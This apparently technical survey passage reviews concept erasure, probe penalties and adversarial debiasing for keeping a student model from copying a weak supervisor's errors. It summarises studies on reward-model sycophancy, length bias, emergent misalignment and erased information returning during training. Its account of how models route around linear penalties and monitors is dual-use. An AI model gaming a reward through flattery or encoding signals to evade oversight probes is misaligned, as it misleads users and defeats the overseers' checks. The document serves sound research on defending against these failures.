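| Supervisor's beliefs | Records of what the supervisor thinks, beyond its labels | What people know, want and misunderstand | Slips and habits that don't involve a belief |
| Weak label | None beyond the training data | Most of the truth, because the supervisor is usually right | None if erasure is complete, but training then favors a constant answer |
| Error indicator | True labels for some examples | Whatever triggers the errors, and also the truth if errors correlate with it | Kinds of error missing from the trusted examples |
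| Suspected cause | A measurement of the cause, often automatic | The part of the cause that does bear on the right answer | Errors with other causes |

Information about people's beliefs is the broadest target, and erasing it would do the most harm. A tutor can't correct a pupil who misreads "It is not false that copper conducts electricity" without working out what the pupil took it to mean. Answering a question that rests on a false assumption requires noticing the assumption, and recognizing flattery requires comparing an answer with the user's opinion. A student with no information about people's beliefs would be worse at all of these tasks, so a penalty on that information should apply only to the part of the student that judges what is true.

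Reward models are useful for comparing the targets because they learn from fallible human judgments, and researchers have tried to correct several known causes of error in them. Most of these corrections change how the reward depends on an attribute but leave information about the attribute in the activations.

### A probe that penalizes sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and subtracted its score from the reward. They used 398 labelled examples, 80% of them for training:

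- 100 multiple-choice questions about opinions on language research, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic.
- 100 multiple-choice questions about whether a film review was positive, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.
- 106 answers to open-ended questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy.
- 92 comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The sycophantic comments shared the user's view and the others were more neutral.

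The film reviews were needed because a probe trained only on opinions learns to penalize all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. They also make the method depend on true labels, since someone has to know which reviews were positive.

For multiple-choice questions, the probe reads the activations at the answer letter. For longer answers, it reads their average over the whole answer. At layer 16, it classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions, which were not in its training data. The new reward was

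adjusted reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

To set λ, the researchers had a language model write 32 comments on each poem in a set. They chose the λ at which the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the original reward across these comments, so that the original reward still counted for more. This method required no true labels, but it did not guarantee that the chosen λ was the best.

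The experiments tested the adjusted reward with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each poem for a user who liked it, a user who disliked it and a user who gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often the comment for the user who liked the poem was more positive than the comment for the user with no opinion, and did the same for the user who disliked it. The positivity gap is the difference between these two percentages. It is 0 for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 for one that always follows it. Starling-LM, which was trained on a reward model's scores, had percentages of 70 and 7, a gap of 63 points.

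With the reward model UltraRM and 300 poems, choosing from more comments widened the gap under the original reward but narrowed it under the adjusted one. With the smaller Starling-RM and 100 poems, choosing from more comments narrowed the gap under both rewards, and more so under the adjusted one.

Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle and that the method requires access to the reward model. They leave the tradeoff between control and performance to future work. The poem test can't measure that tradeoff because a poem has no correct verdict, so a smaller gap shows less deference to the user but not better judgment. They used the adjusted reward only to choose among finished answers, and training a language model on it could exploit the probe's mistakes more heavily.

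For a weak supervisor, an equivalent probe would detect answers that contain the same kinds of errors as the supervisor's. A few hundred trusted labels might be enough to train one, while LEACE could need thousands to erase *e*. The probe needs fewer because it only has to find one direction that predicts the behaviour well, while an eraser has to find the exact direction that removes all linear information about the behaviour.

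### Separating length from quality

Length is the easiest suspected cause to measure, since a program can count words. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model two linear heads that take the same features as input. They trained the sum of the two heads' scores to predict which answer people preferred. Training also pushed one head's scores to correlate with length and the other's not to. They then discarded the length head and used the other as the reward.

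A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, with little change in overall accuracy:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. From these figures, we can calculate that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher about 78% of the time, and ODIN did so about 73% of the time. A reward can therefore have almost no correlation with length across all answers and still usually be higher for the longer of two answers to the same question.

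The test treats the raters' choices as correct, as did the reward-modelling experiments by Burns and colleagues. A reward model that avoided the raters' bias towards length could therefore score lower.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a second model to learn how the reward depends on length. The reward model then learns to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the second model's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. If the second model can represent nonlinear relationships, this approach can also detect length preferences that a simple correlation would miss.

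### Fixing one error and leaving another

Suppose a rater compares 1,000 pairs of answers, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. In 600 pairs, the answers are similar in length and tone, and the rater picks the correct one. In another 200, one answer is much longer, and the rater always picks it. In the last 200, one answer sounds much more confident, and the rater always picks that one. The rater's pick is correct half the time in each of these two groups, so length causes 100 mistakes and tone causes another 100.

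A reward model that can detect correctness, length and tone fits the rater's choices perfectly by copying both of the rater's habits, so it is right on 800 pairs. If we erase all information about length, the model can no longer distinguish the 200 pairs with unequal lengths from the 600 ordinary ones. The rater picked the correct answer in 700 of the 800 pairs in these two groups, so the best-fitting model now favors the correct answer in all of them, but still follows tone in the other 200. It is right on 900 pairs and would show no length bias in a test, but it still repeats half of the rater's mistakes.

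Erasing length can also introduce errors. Suppose we add 100 pairs in which both answers are correct but the longer one is better because it includes a necessary step. If erasing length also erases the information about whether that step is present, the model has to guess and gets about 50 of these pairs wrong, which cancels half of the improvement.

A penalty on the error indicator could cover both habits without anyone identifying them first. But 50 trusted pairs would contain only about 10 errors, too few to fit an eraser. A person reading those 10 might still notice that the rater's wrong choices were long or confident. We could then measure length and confidence in all 1,000 pairs and target those instead.

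### Correcting several causes at once

Li and colleagues tested their mutual-information penalty on length and flattery together. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to 40% of their training examples, putting it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, was 67.3% without a penalty, 68.4% with a penalty on length and 70.0% with penalties on both. They didn't run the model with only the length penalty on their flattery test, so they didn't directly measure how many flattery errors remained.

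Adding one penalty can also weaken another. In the flattery test, the worse answer in each pair contained the phrase. Accuracy was 82.6% without a penalty and 88.6% with a penalty on flattery alone, but 84.4% with penalties on both flattery and length. When 80% of the training examples contained the phrase, adding the length penalty lowered accuracy less, from 86.2% to 85.1%.

Length bias was harder to remove than formatting bias. In separate experiments, the penalty reduced the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, but it cut the reward model's preference for bold answers from 89.0% to 51.2%. The researchers had created the bold preference by marking the bold version of otherwise identical answers as better in 0.7% of the training pairs. One likely reason is that bold text in those pairs had nothing to do with quality, whereas longer answers are sometimes better,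 so the ordinary training loss works against removing length bias.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only a reward model's last layer, which is linear. For each attribute on a fixed list, they estimate *C*, the covariance between the activations and a learned measure of the attribute. They then replace the weights *w* with

w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

When λ is 1, the reward has zero covariance with the attribute on the data used to estimate *C*. For a new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct based on how strongly they affect the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred.

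Correcting one attribute raised accuracy, averaged over five reward models, by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on three benchmarks. Correcting several raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. This supports the idea that removing one cause leaves errors from others, though the first correction brought most of the gain. Many errors remained even after the combined corrections. One model's accuracy on pairs where style conflicts with human preference rose from 20.3% but reached only 56.1%.

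Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the reward most without reducing accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount. With a weak supervisor, this limit would preserve some of the supervisor's errors, because correcting them also reduces agreement with its labels.

### Distribution matching and adversaries

Another way to remove an attribute's influence is to make the reward follow the same distribution whether or not the attribute is present. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between two groups in the average value of any function from a chosen set. If the set is suitable, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

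In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" began the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. The researchers trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test question. Without a penalty, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of the questions. A penalty that matched the rewards of answers with and without the phrase, across all answers, reduced this to 62.6%. Matching them separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected answers reduced it to 19.8%.

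The preferred answers in this experiment were the correct ones, so grouping by preference was the same as grouping by truth. With a weak supervisor, grouping by its labels would penalize the truthful student instead of the imitator. Among the 500 statements that supervisor A marks as false, the imitator always answers "false", so its answers carry no information about which statements are double negatives. The truthful student answers "true" on exactly the 100 double negatives in that group, so its answers identify all of them. The same happens among the statements A marks as true. The penalty is 0.72 bits for the truthful student and zero for the imitator.

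Neither version of matching was always better, even with correct labels. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews after making certain topics misleading in the training data. On film reviews, average accuracy was about 74% without a penalty, 88% with overall matching and 59% with matching within groups. On shoe reviews, it was about 63%, 62% and 83% respectively.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient reversal without specifying a cause. Its reward model splits its features into two parts and computes the reward only from the first. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to keep information about preferences out of that part. This is meant to move irrelevant attributes, such as length, into the second part.

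On maths problems, the average reward varied least between answers of different lengths with the full method, which had a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation was 0.13 without the adversary, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for MMD. Another experiment used training dialogues in which a stock opening phrase appeared mostly in preferred answers. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both answers, accuracy was 70.6% with the full method, 67.3% without the adversary and 59.2% for an ordinary reward model.

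The training objective doesn't explain why the method resists the stock phrase. The phrase helps predict which answer people preferred, so the adversary should push it out of the second part and into the first, where the reward can use it. A supervisor's systematic errors also help predict the weak labels, so the objective gives no clear reason to expect the method to exclude them either.

### Modelling beliefs instead of erasing them

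If we know what a supervisor believed, we may be able to recover the truth from a mistaken label. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They begin with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour. If we know the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball, we can treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good.

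Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator assigns a value to each feature of the robot's behaviour and adds up the values:

feedback = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

For example, suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a video that seems to show the hand near the ball and grasping it, and 2 points to a video in which the hand is near the ball but clearly not grasping it. Being near the ball is therefore worth 2 points and grasping it is worth 8. If the hand in the first video was not really grasping the ball, its behaviour deserves 2 points. We could infer only the sum of the two values from the first video alone. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

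In the running example, this approach could correct supervisor A's labels completely by reversing those on all 200 double negatives. A overlooks "not" in "It is not false that copper conducts electricity", so it reads the sentence as "It is false that copper conducts electricity" and rejects it. Its label is therefore evidence that copper does conduct electricity. But if we wrongly believed that A also misread single negatives, reversing its labels on those would introduce new errors.

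The result assumes that we know how the evaluator's beliefs depend on what they observe. Lang and Forré relax this assumption, requiring only a model flexible enough to represent those beliefs, and suggest adapting a large pretrained model. Their work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how accurate such a model would be in practice.

Erasing beliefs from the student would remove the knowledge needed for this correction. A separate network could hold the belief model and correct the labels before the student trains on them, much like Wen and colleagues' error model.

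### Where error labels come from

Penalties on the error indicator need examples with known errors, and every way of finding these examples favors some kinds of error over others. Trusted sets tend to favor questions that experts can answer with confidence, so they may omit the hard cases where supervisors err most. Experts can also share the supervisor's mistakes. When choosing film reviews to train their sycophancy probe, Papadatos and Freedman kept the ones that Llama 2 classified correctly with the most confidence. They did this because they define sycophancy as agreeing with a user despite knowing better, but it leaves doubtful cases out of that part of the training data.

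Disagreement between supervisors can reveal errors without trusted labels. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) models each rater's judgments as depending on some of the hidden factors behind an answer. If one rater uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, they share only factors 3 and 4. The paper proves that a model can recover the shared factors, given enough variety among answers and raters.

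These are the right factors only if every rater uses all the relevant ones and no irrelevant factor influences them all. A bias that all the raters share looks like part of the truth. And if only one of three raters notices a subtle flaw in an answer, a majority vote would mark that rater's correct judgment as a mistake.

Later outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or approved software crashes, can reveal mistakes that all supervisors made. But people often learn the outcome only when they acted on the supervisor's approval. Suppose people check only the statements that a supervisor marks as true. Supervisor B wrongly rejected 200 true statements, but the checks miss these errors because they cover only the 300 statements B accepted, all of which are true.

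For supervisor A, the same checks cover 400 true statements and 100 false ones. They find 100 errors but miss the 100 true statements that A rejected. In this sample, A's label is wrong exactly when the statement is false, so erasing information about A's errors would also erase information about which statements are true. Checking a random sample of rejected statements as well would avoid this, but in some settings that is expensive or risky, since it could mean running software that a reviewer had judged unsafe.

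## Training after erasure and the return of erased information

In most tests so far, researchers applied an eraser to a finished model. Erased information is harder to keep out of a student that is still learning from weak labels, because each further training step rewards the student for matching its supervisor, errors included.

### How weak labels reinforce the supervisor's errors

Suppose that the student ends in a logistic head, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability of "true". With cross-entropy loss, each training step changes every weight by

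change in weight = μ × average of (residual × activation)

where μ is the step size and the residual is the weak label minus the student's prediction.

The best-fitting truthful student under supervisor A gives "true" a probability of 80% on true statements and 20% on false ones. As in the LEACE example, one of its activations holds *y* and another holds *w*, but the head uses only *y* so far.

| Statements | *y* | *w* | Prediction | Residual | Residual × *y* | Residual × *w* |
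|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +1 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 400 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | −1 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | | | | | 0 | 0.32 |

Training therefore leaves the weight on *y* unchanged at first and increases the weight on *w*. With μ set to 1, the probability the student assigns to the right answer on double negatives falls from 80% to 74% after one step and 62% after three. After six steps it is 46%, so the student gives the supervisor's answer on all 200 double negatives. By then, the weight on *y* has also fallen, from 1.39 to 1.20.

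An activation that only marks double negatives is not reinforced in this way, because the residual is −0.8 on half of them and +0.8 on the other half.

More generally, this truthful student's residual averages zero both among true statements and among false ones. The push on any activation therefore equals its covariance with the weak label within each group, averaged over the two groups. This is the linear part of what *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls conditional leakage, and erasers often leave it behind. When Pont and Garth tested erasers on biographies, most met the limit on overall linear leakage but still leaked a lot within each profession. That fits the earlier finding that refitting a profession classifier after LEACE brought back much of its gender bias.

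Training also changes the layers below the head. On each statement, it pushes an activation in proportion to the residual times the head's weight on that activation. For the activation that holds *y*, the push is +0.28 on a true statement without a double negative and −1.11 on a true statement with one. If the earlier layers can detect double negatives, these pushes can change them until the activation that held the truth holds the weak label instead. Deleting a separate direction for the supervisor can't prevent this, because the student can then produce the weak label without one.

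### Four ways to combine erasure with training

Erasure and training can be combined in at least four ways, which differ in what they keep blocked at the chosen layer:

| Schedule | What stays blocked | How the information can return |
|---|---|---|
| Erase once, then train | Nothing | In the deleted direction, another direction, a later layer or a nonlinear code |
| Keep a fixed projection in the network | The directions deleted at the start | In another direction, a later layer or a nonlinear code |
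| Refit the eraser at every step | All linear information about the concept, if the estimates are accurate | In a later layer or a nonlinear code |
| Train a live adversary | Whatever the adversary can currently read | In a later layer or a code that the adversary can't read |

**Erasing once** means building the projection into the weights that produce the activations and then training as usual. If the head keeps its old weight on the deleted direction, the first training step can start to put information about the weak label back into that direction. If the head's weight there is also zero, the direction gets no gradient at first, because the head's weight gets a gradient only when the activation along the direction is non-zero, and the weights producing that activation get one only when the head's weight is non-zero. But training can still change the activation that holds the truth.

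A fixed projection keeps the deleted direction empty, but it is computed from the activations at one point in training. As training continues, earlier layers can put the same information in a different direction. Later layers can also recompute the information from what remains. For example, deleting the direction that marks double negatives may leave the words "not" and "false" in the activations, and a later layer can combine them.

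**Refitting the eraser** removes new directions as they appear. LEACE takes little enough compute to refit repeatedly, and it can update its averages and covariances from each batch without storing the activations. But averages from old batches describe an older version of the network, so they have to be replaced as the student changes. For supervisor A, the eraser also has to be task-conditional, because ordinary LEACE doesn't detect A's errors.

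Refitting has a major advantage if the eraser sits directly before a linear head. With task-conditional LEACE, the argument about averages behind the LEACE theorem applies within each true label, so no linear head can have a lower loss than the truthful student's 0.722 bits. The head can reach that loss only by giving the same probability to every statement with the same true label. A nonlinear code would be useless because the head can't decode it and no layer follows the head. If the model normalizes its activations before the head, the eraser has to come after the normalization.

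This result requires exact averages for all the training statements. By the earlier calculation, estimating them at a layer with 4,096 activations could take thousands of trusted labels. The student would also have to process the trusted statements again whenever its activations changed much. With too few trusted statements, the student could learn to imitate its supervisor through directions that the eraser estimates badly.

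**A live adversary** can detect nonlinear codes, so it can block more than LEACE at a middle layer. But it has to relearn its task whenever the student changes its code, and it may never learn to read a complicated one, as in the extreme case of the Alignment Research Center's obfuscated simulator. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* describes a milder version. Its method trains an encoder to keep useful information while hiding a concept from a family of smooth functions. A few rounds of training without the erasure term can help the encoder preserve information, but too many can produce representations too complex for those functions to constrain. This is a reason to start penalizing a student early, before it has trained long on weak labels.

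### Language models that relearn a removed concept

The new training data matters as much as the schedule. In the most relevant experiments, the new data, like weak labels, rewarded the model for using the concept that researchers had removed.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested a simple version of erasing once and continuing to train. They fine-tuned small language models to recognize names of people, places and organizations, and ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models on the same task, which directly rewards recognizing places.

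DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the removal, then rose to 0.915 after two epochs (passes through the data) of retraining and 0.928 after eight. The concept also shifted toward an earlier layer. Before the removal, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and an earlier layer had the largest, at 20%. The neurons that came to represent the concept tended to be ones that had already represented something similar. A penalty based only on the last layer could have missed the change.

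Lo and colleagues removed far more than a concept eraser would, so the size of the initial drop is weak evidence about the effect of erasing supervisor errors. But the experiment shows how quickly a network can rebuild something that helps it predict its labels. Recovery also didn't depend on which neurons they removed. When they removed a random half of the neurons from another model, DistilGPT2, its F1 fell from 0.443 to 0.219, then rose to 0.453 after eight epochs.

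Information can also survive in parts of the model that the eraser doesn't edit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) finds that existing erasure methods for language models leave knowledge recoverable through relearning, which is training that directly rewards the erased knowledge. This is partly because these methods mainly edit the model's MLP layers and leave out its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at the start of the network. Across 18 concepts, also editing the embeddings reduced the accuracy that models regained by up to 33% for existing methods and up to 50% for the paper's own variant. Similarly, if a student's first layers still represent the words that mislead the supervisor, later layers can compute from this where the supervisor errs.

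### Blocking features throughout training

The closest published test of keeping a fixed block in place is *BLOCK-EM*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026). They studied emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts behaving badly in unrelated ones. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one epoch, 40% of its answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, up from 0% before training.

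To find the internal features responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features that people can often interpret. They chose 20 features at layer 20 of 32. Strengthening these features in the original model caused misaligned answers, and weakening them in the fine-tuned model reduced such answers. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that applied whenever one of the features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in a frozen copy of the original model.

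During one epoch, the penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 21% with λ at 1,000, and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, although 12% of the answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Penalizing 20 random features had no benefit. The penalty reduced this side effect of training, but the model still learned to give bad financial advice, as it was trained to do.

With more training, the misalignment came back. After two epochs with λ at 3,000, it was about 32%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran several tests to find out how it returned:

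- The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model wasn't reactivating the blocked features.
- Misalignment also returned when they froze every layer after layer 20, so it didn't depend on changes in the later layers.
- Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's, as the model generated each word, eliminated the misalignment. The signal was therefore already present at layer 20.
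- A new search at layer 20 found other features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, though on average their effect was only about 0.6 times that of the original 20.

Together, these results suggest that the earlier layers had moved the signal into directions the penalty didn't cover. When the researchers penalized a larger set of 100 features, including some from the new search, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training. This supports updating the penalized set as the model changes, although the researchers updated it only once and also made it larger.

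The training data partly rewarded the general tendency to give harmful answers that the penalty was blocking. This tendency helps a model produce bad financial advice, but the data didn't require harmful answers on other subjects. Weak labels contain the supervisor's errors, so training on them more directly rewards a student for getting around a penalty. If a fixed penalty can fail within two epochs under the weaker reward from the financial data, researchers shouldn't rely on one when training on weak labels.

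In the same study, a penalty on features at the last layer was much less effective than one at layer 20, which complicates the argument for working close to the output. One possible reason is that the researchers had no autoencoder for that exact model, so they used one trained on a related version. The penalty also covered only selected features, whereas the calculation for a linear head requires removing all the linear information.

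### Recovery when the new data doesn't reward the concept

An erased concept can return even when a model is fine-tuned on unrelated data. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) removed the concept of a gun from image generators and then fine-tuned them on four photographs of a dog. They measured the attack success rate, where a lower rate means the model suppresses the concept more effectively.

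Recovery depended on both the erasure method and the kind of fine-tuning. With an erasure method called ESD, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common way to teach an image generator a new subject, but only to 0.06 and 0.10 with two other fine-tuning methods. With another erasure method, UCE, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.10 after DreamBooth.

Li and colleagues think erasure is fragile when it changes parts of the network that later training tends to preserve. They identified 30 attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of the input, whose outputs changed little during ordinary fine-tuning. Their method erases without changing these heads. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0.06 with this restriction and 0.34 without it.

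However, protecting 30 random heads kept the rate to 0.04, so the choice of heads made little difference on this measure. The choice mattered more in a harder test that searches for prompts that bring back the concept, where the rate after fine-tuning was 0.16 with the stable heads protected and 0.42 with the random ones. The paper offers no general guarantee for cases where the new data directly teaches the erased concept, as weak labels do.

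*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies such accidental recovery in networks that compute logical formulas. After one clause of a formula was erased, fine-tuning the network on unrelated clauses could bring back knowledge of the erased clause. This fine-tuning mostly moved the weights in the opposite direction to the erasure, so it was largely undoing the erasure rather than learning the clause in a new way. If an eraser changes a student's weights only slightly, the erased information might be just as easy to restore.

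Training without a reward for the concept can also have the opposite effect. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them. They then penalized the output for one feature, B, until it was almost zero. In 100 networks where B shared a direction with another feature, restoring only that output's bias raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. The compressing layer had stayed fixed, so it still carried most of the information about B.

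When that layer trained too, at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias no longer worked (AUROC 0.501). A linear probe's score on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. B's signal interfered with the other features, so training on the other outputs could weaken it even without a penalty on B. More flexible predictors could still detect traces of the signal.

Weak labels reverse this incentive. Information about when supervisor A errs helps the student's main output match the labels, so training rewards strengthening it. If someone penalized only the student's answers and later removed the penalty, the student could easily return to imitating the supervisor, because its activations would still contain that information.

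### Debiased encoders after fine-tuning

Fairness research is an intermediate case, because training on biased data rewards a bias only as far as it helps predict the labels. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether an encoder stays debiased after further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with a debiasing method, discarded its classification head, and then fine-tuned the encoder and a new head without debiasing.

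One bias was a tendency to label harmless sentences as hate speech because they named a group, as in "I am a Muslim". The researchers split a hate-speech dataset in half, using one half for each stage. They measured how far the rate of false alarms for each group's name differed from the overall rate, and added up the differences:

| Training | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Second half only, no debiasing | 21.50 |
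| Both halves, no debiasing | 17.67 |
| Both halves, debiasing on the first half | 10.02 |
| Second half only, with debiasing | 4.82 |

Debiasing in the first stage therefore had a lasting benefit, but debiasing during the final training worked better. These runs debiased the model with a penalty for relying on a list of group names, not with an adversary.

Adversarial debiasing gave less consistent results. Its benefit lasted in a test on tweets in African American English, which classifiers often wrongly flag as toxic. Accuracy on these tweets was 79.0% after two ordinary stages and 81.2% when the first stage used an adversary to hide dialect. In a test of gender stereotypes, the performance gap was 9.27 points with an adversary in the first stage and 10.54 without one. But models that skipped the first stage had a gap of 8.04, so the first stage widened the gap even with an adversary.

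Freezing the debiased encoder did not reliably help. It reduced the bias score from 12.23 to 7.82 for one pair of hate-speech datasets but raised it from 6.86 to 8.24 when Jin and colleagues swapped the datasets. On the dialect tweets, freezing lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less expressive, which may leave the model relying on simple but misleading cues. A frozen student could similarly fail to develop the features it needs to identify correct answers, while its head could still learn from any remaining information about the supervisor.

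Other studies are less optimistic about debiasing first. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. It also reports that pretraining still matters, since simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had little effect on a pretrained model. According to *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024), a debiased model that is fine-tuned on biased data ends up roughly at least as biased as it was before fine-tuning. Debiasing can lower this minimum, but the fine-tuning data determines how far the model's bias rises above it.

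Correcting the labels, as Wen and colleagues did with their error model, is the weak-supervision equivalent of improving the data. An eraser leaves the labels unchanged, so for as long as training continues, it has to counteract the incentive to imitate their errors.

### Whether training would find a nonlinear code

Refitting LEACE at a middle layer would stop the student from moving the information to another linear direction. *LEACE* suggests building its layer-by-layer erasure into pretraining or fine-tuning, but leaves open whether gradient-based training would get around the erasure by encoding the concept in completely nonlinear ways. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

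A simple example suggests how erased information could return. Supervisor B rejects 200 true statements because they are unfamiliar. Suppose that several activations are slightly positive on some of these statements and slightly negative on others, and that a later layer treats a large value of either sign as evidence for "false". The truthful student's residual is negative on these statements, so training pushes each activation further from zero.

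If the positive and negative values balance, the averages on B's errors and on its correct labels stay equal, so there is no difference for the eraser to remove. If they don't quite balance, the eraser deletes one combination of the activations, but other combinations can still carry the mark. A later layer can detect the mark with two ordinary units, one that responds to positive values and one to negative values.

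The BLOCK-EM experiments can't settle the question because their penalty covered so few features that the model could use other linear directions. Edits to finished models can't settle it either, because the network can't adapt to the eraser. A direct test would train a student on weak labels while refitting a task-conditional eraser at a middle layer, using a dataset with enough true labels for accurate estimates. If the student began to repeat its supervisor's errors while linear probes at that layer stayed at chance within each true label, later layers would have to be decoding a nonlinear code or recomputing the errors from other information.

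A second group of students could have a linear head directly after the eraser. By the calculation above, they would gain nothing from a nonlinear code, so they should remain truthful. If they also imitated the supervisor, the likely cause would be inaccurate estimates of what to erase.

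## Tests of how much supervisor information remains

A student's activations can retain information that the adversary or eraser used in training doesn't detect, so that tool's score can't show whether a penalty worked. A separate audit after training gives better evidence. The auditor first freezes the student, so that it can't adapt to the audit, and records its activations on new statements with trusted labels. The auditor then trains new probes to predict the error indicator *e* from these activations, and finally examines the student's answers.

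| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train new linear probes on some of the statements and score them on the rest | Linear probes find no information about errors | Information about errors survived, whatever the training adversary scored |
| 2. Repeat with several kinds of nonlinear probe | These probes find nothing either, though a more complicated code could remain | If the student passed test 1, the penalty only made the information harder to read |
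| 3. Repeat tests 1 and 2 separately among true statements and among false ones | The probes find nothing beyond what the true label reveals | The activations contain conditional leakage, which later layers could use to copy errors |
| 4. Try the probes on random labels and on a property known to be present | The earlier results are credible | The probes are memorizing, or are too weak for a pass to mean much |
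| 5. Count how often the student repeats the supervisor's errors | The student doesn't copy the kinds of error in the test | The student repeats its supervisor's errors, whatever the probes found |

A truthful student can fail the first three tests, because it may have to recognize double negatives to answer correctly. The auditor can learn what scores to expect by running the same tests on two other copies of the student, one trained on true labels and one trained on weak labels without the penalty.

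### Fresh probes after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, show why the probes must be new. They trained a network to classify tweets and used gradient reversal to hide a trait of each tweet's author, such as race, which they inferred from dialect. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

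Elazar and Goldberg found that an encoder trained to judge sentiment still carried information about race after the adversary's accuracy at predicting race had fallen to 49.0%, which is about chance. They froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets left out of the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes. The adversary ended near 50% in all four cases below, but new classifiers did better:

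| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

A likelier explanation than overfitting is that the adversary trained against an encoder that changed at every step, while the new classifier trained on a fixed one. If overfitting were the cause, the encoder would hide the attribute in its training tweets but not in new ones. Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets, and these scored 58.1% to 64.3% on the other 10%, so the encoder hadn't hidden the attribute even in its own training data.

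Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. For sentiment and race, none of the wider adversaries did better than the original. Raising λ to 3 increased the new classifier's accuracy to 60.2%, and raising it to 5 left the network unable to learn the task. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network again failed to learn. For age, the best result came from raising λ to 5, which reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 53.2% but also reduced task accuracy by 3.5 points.

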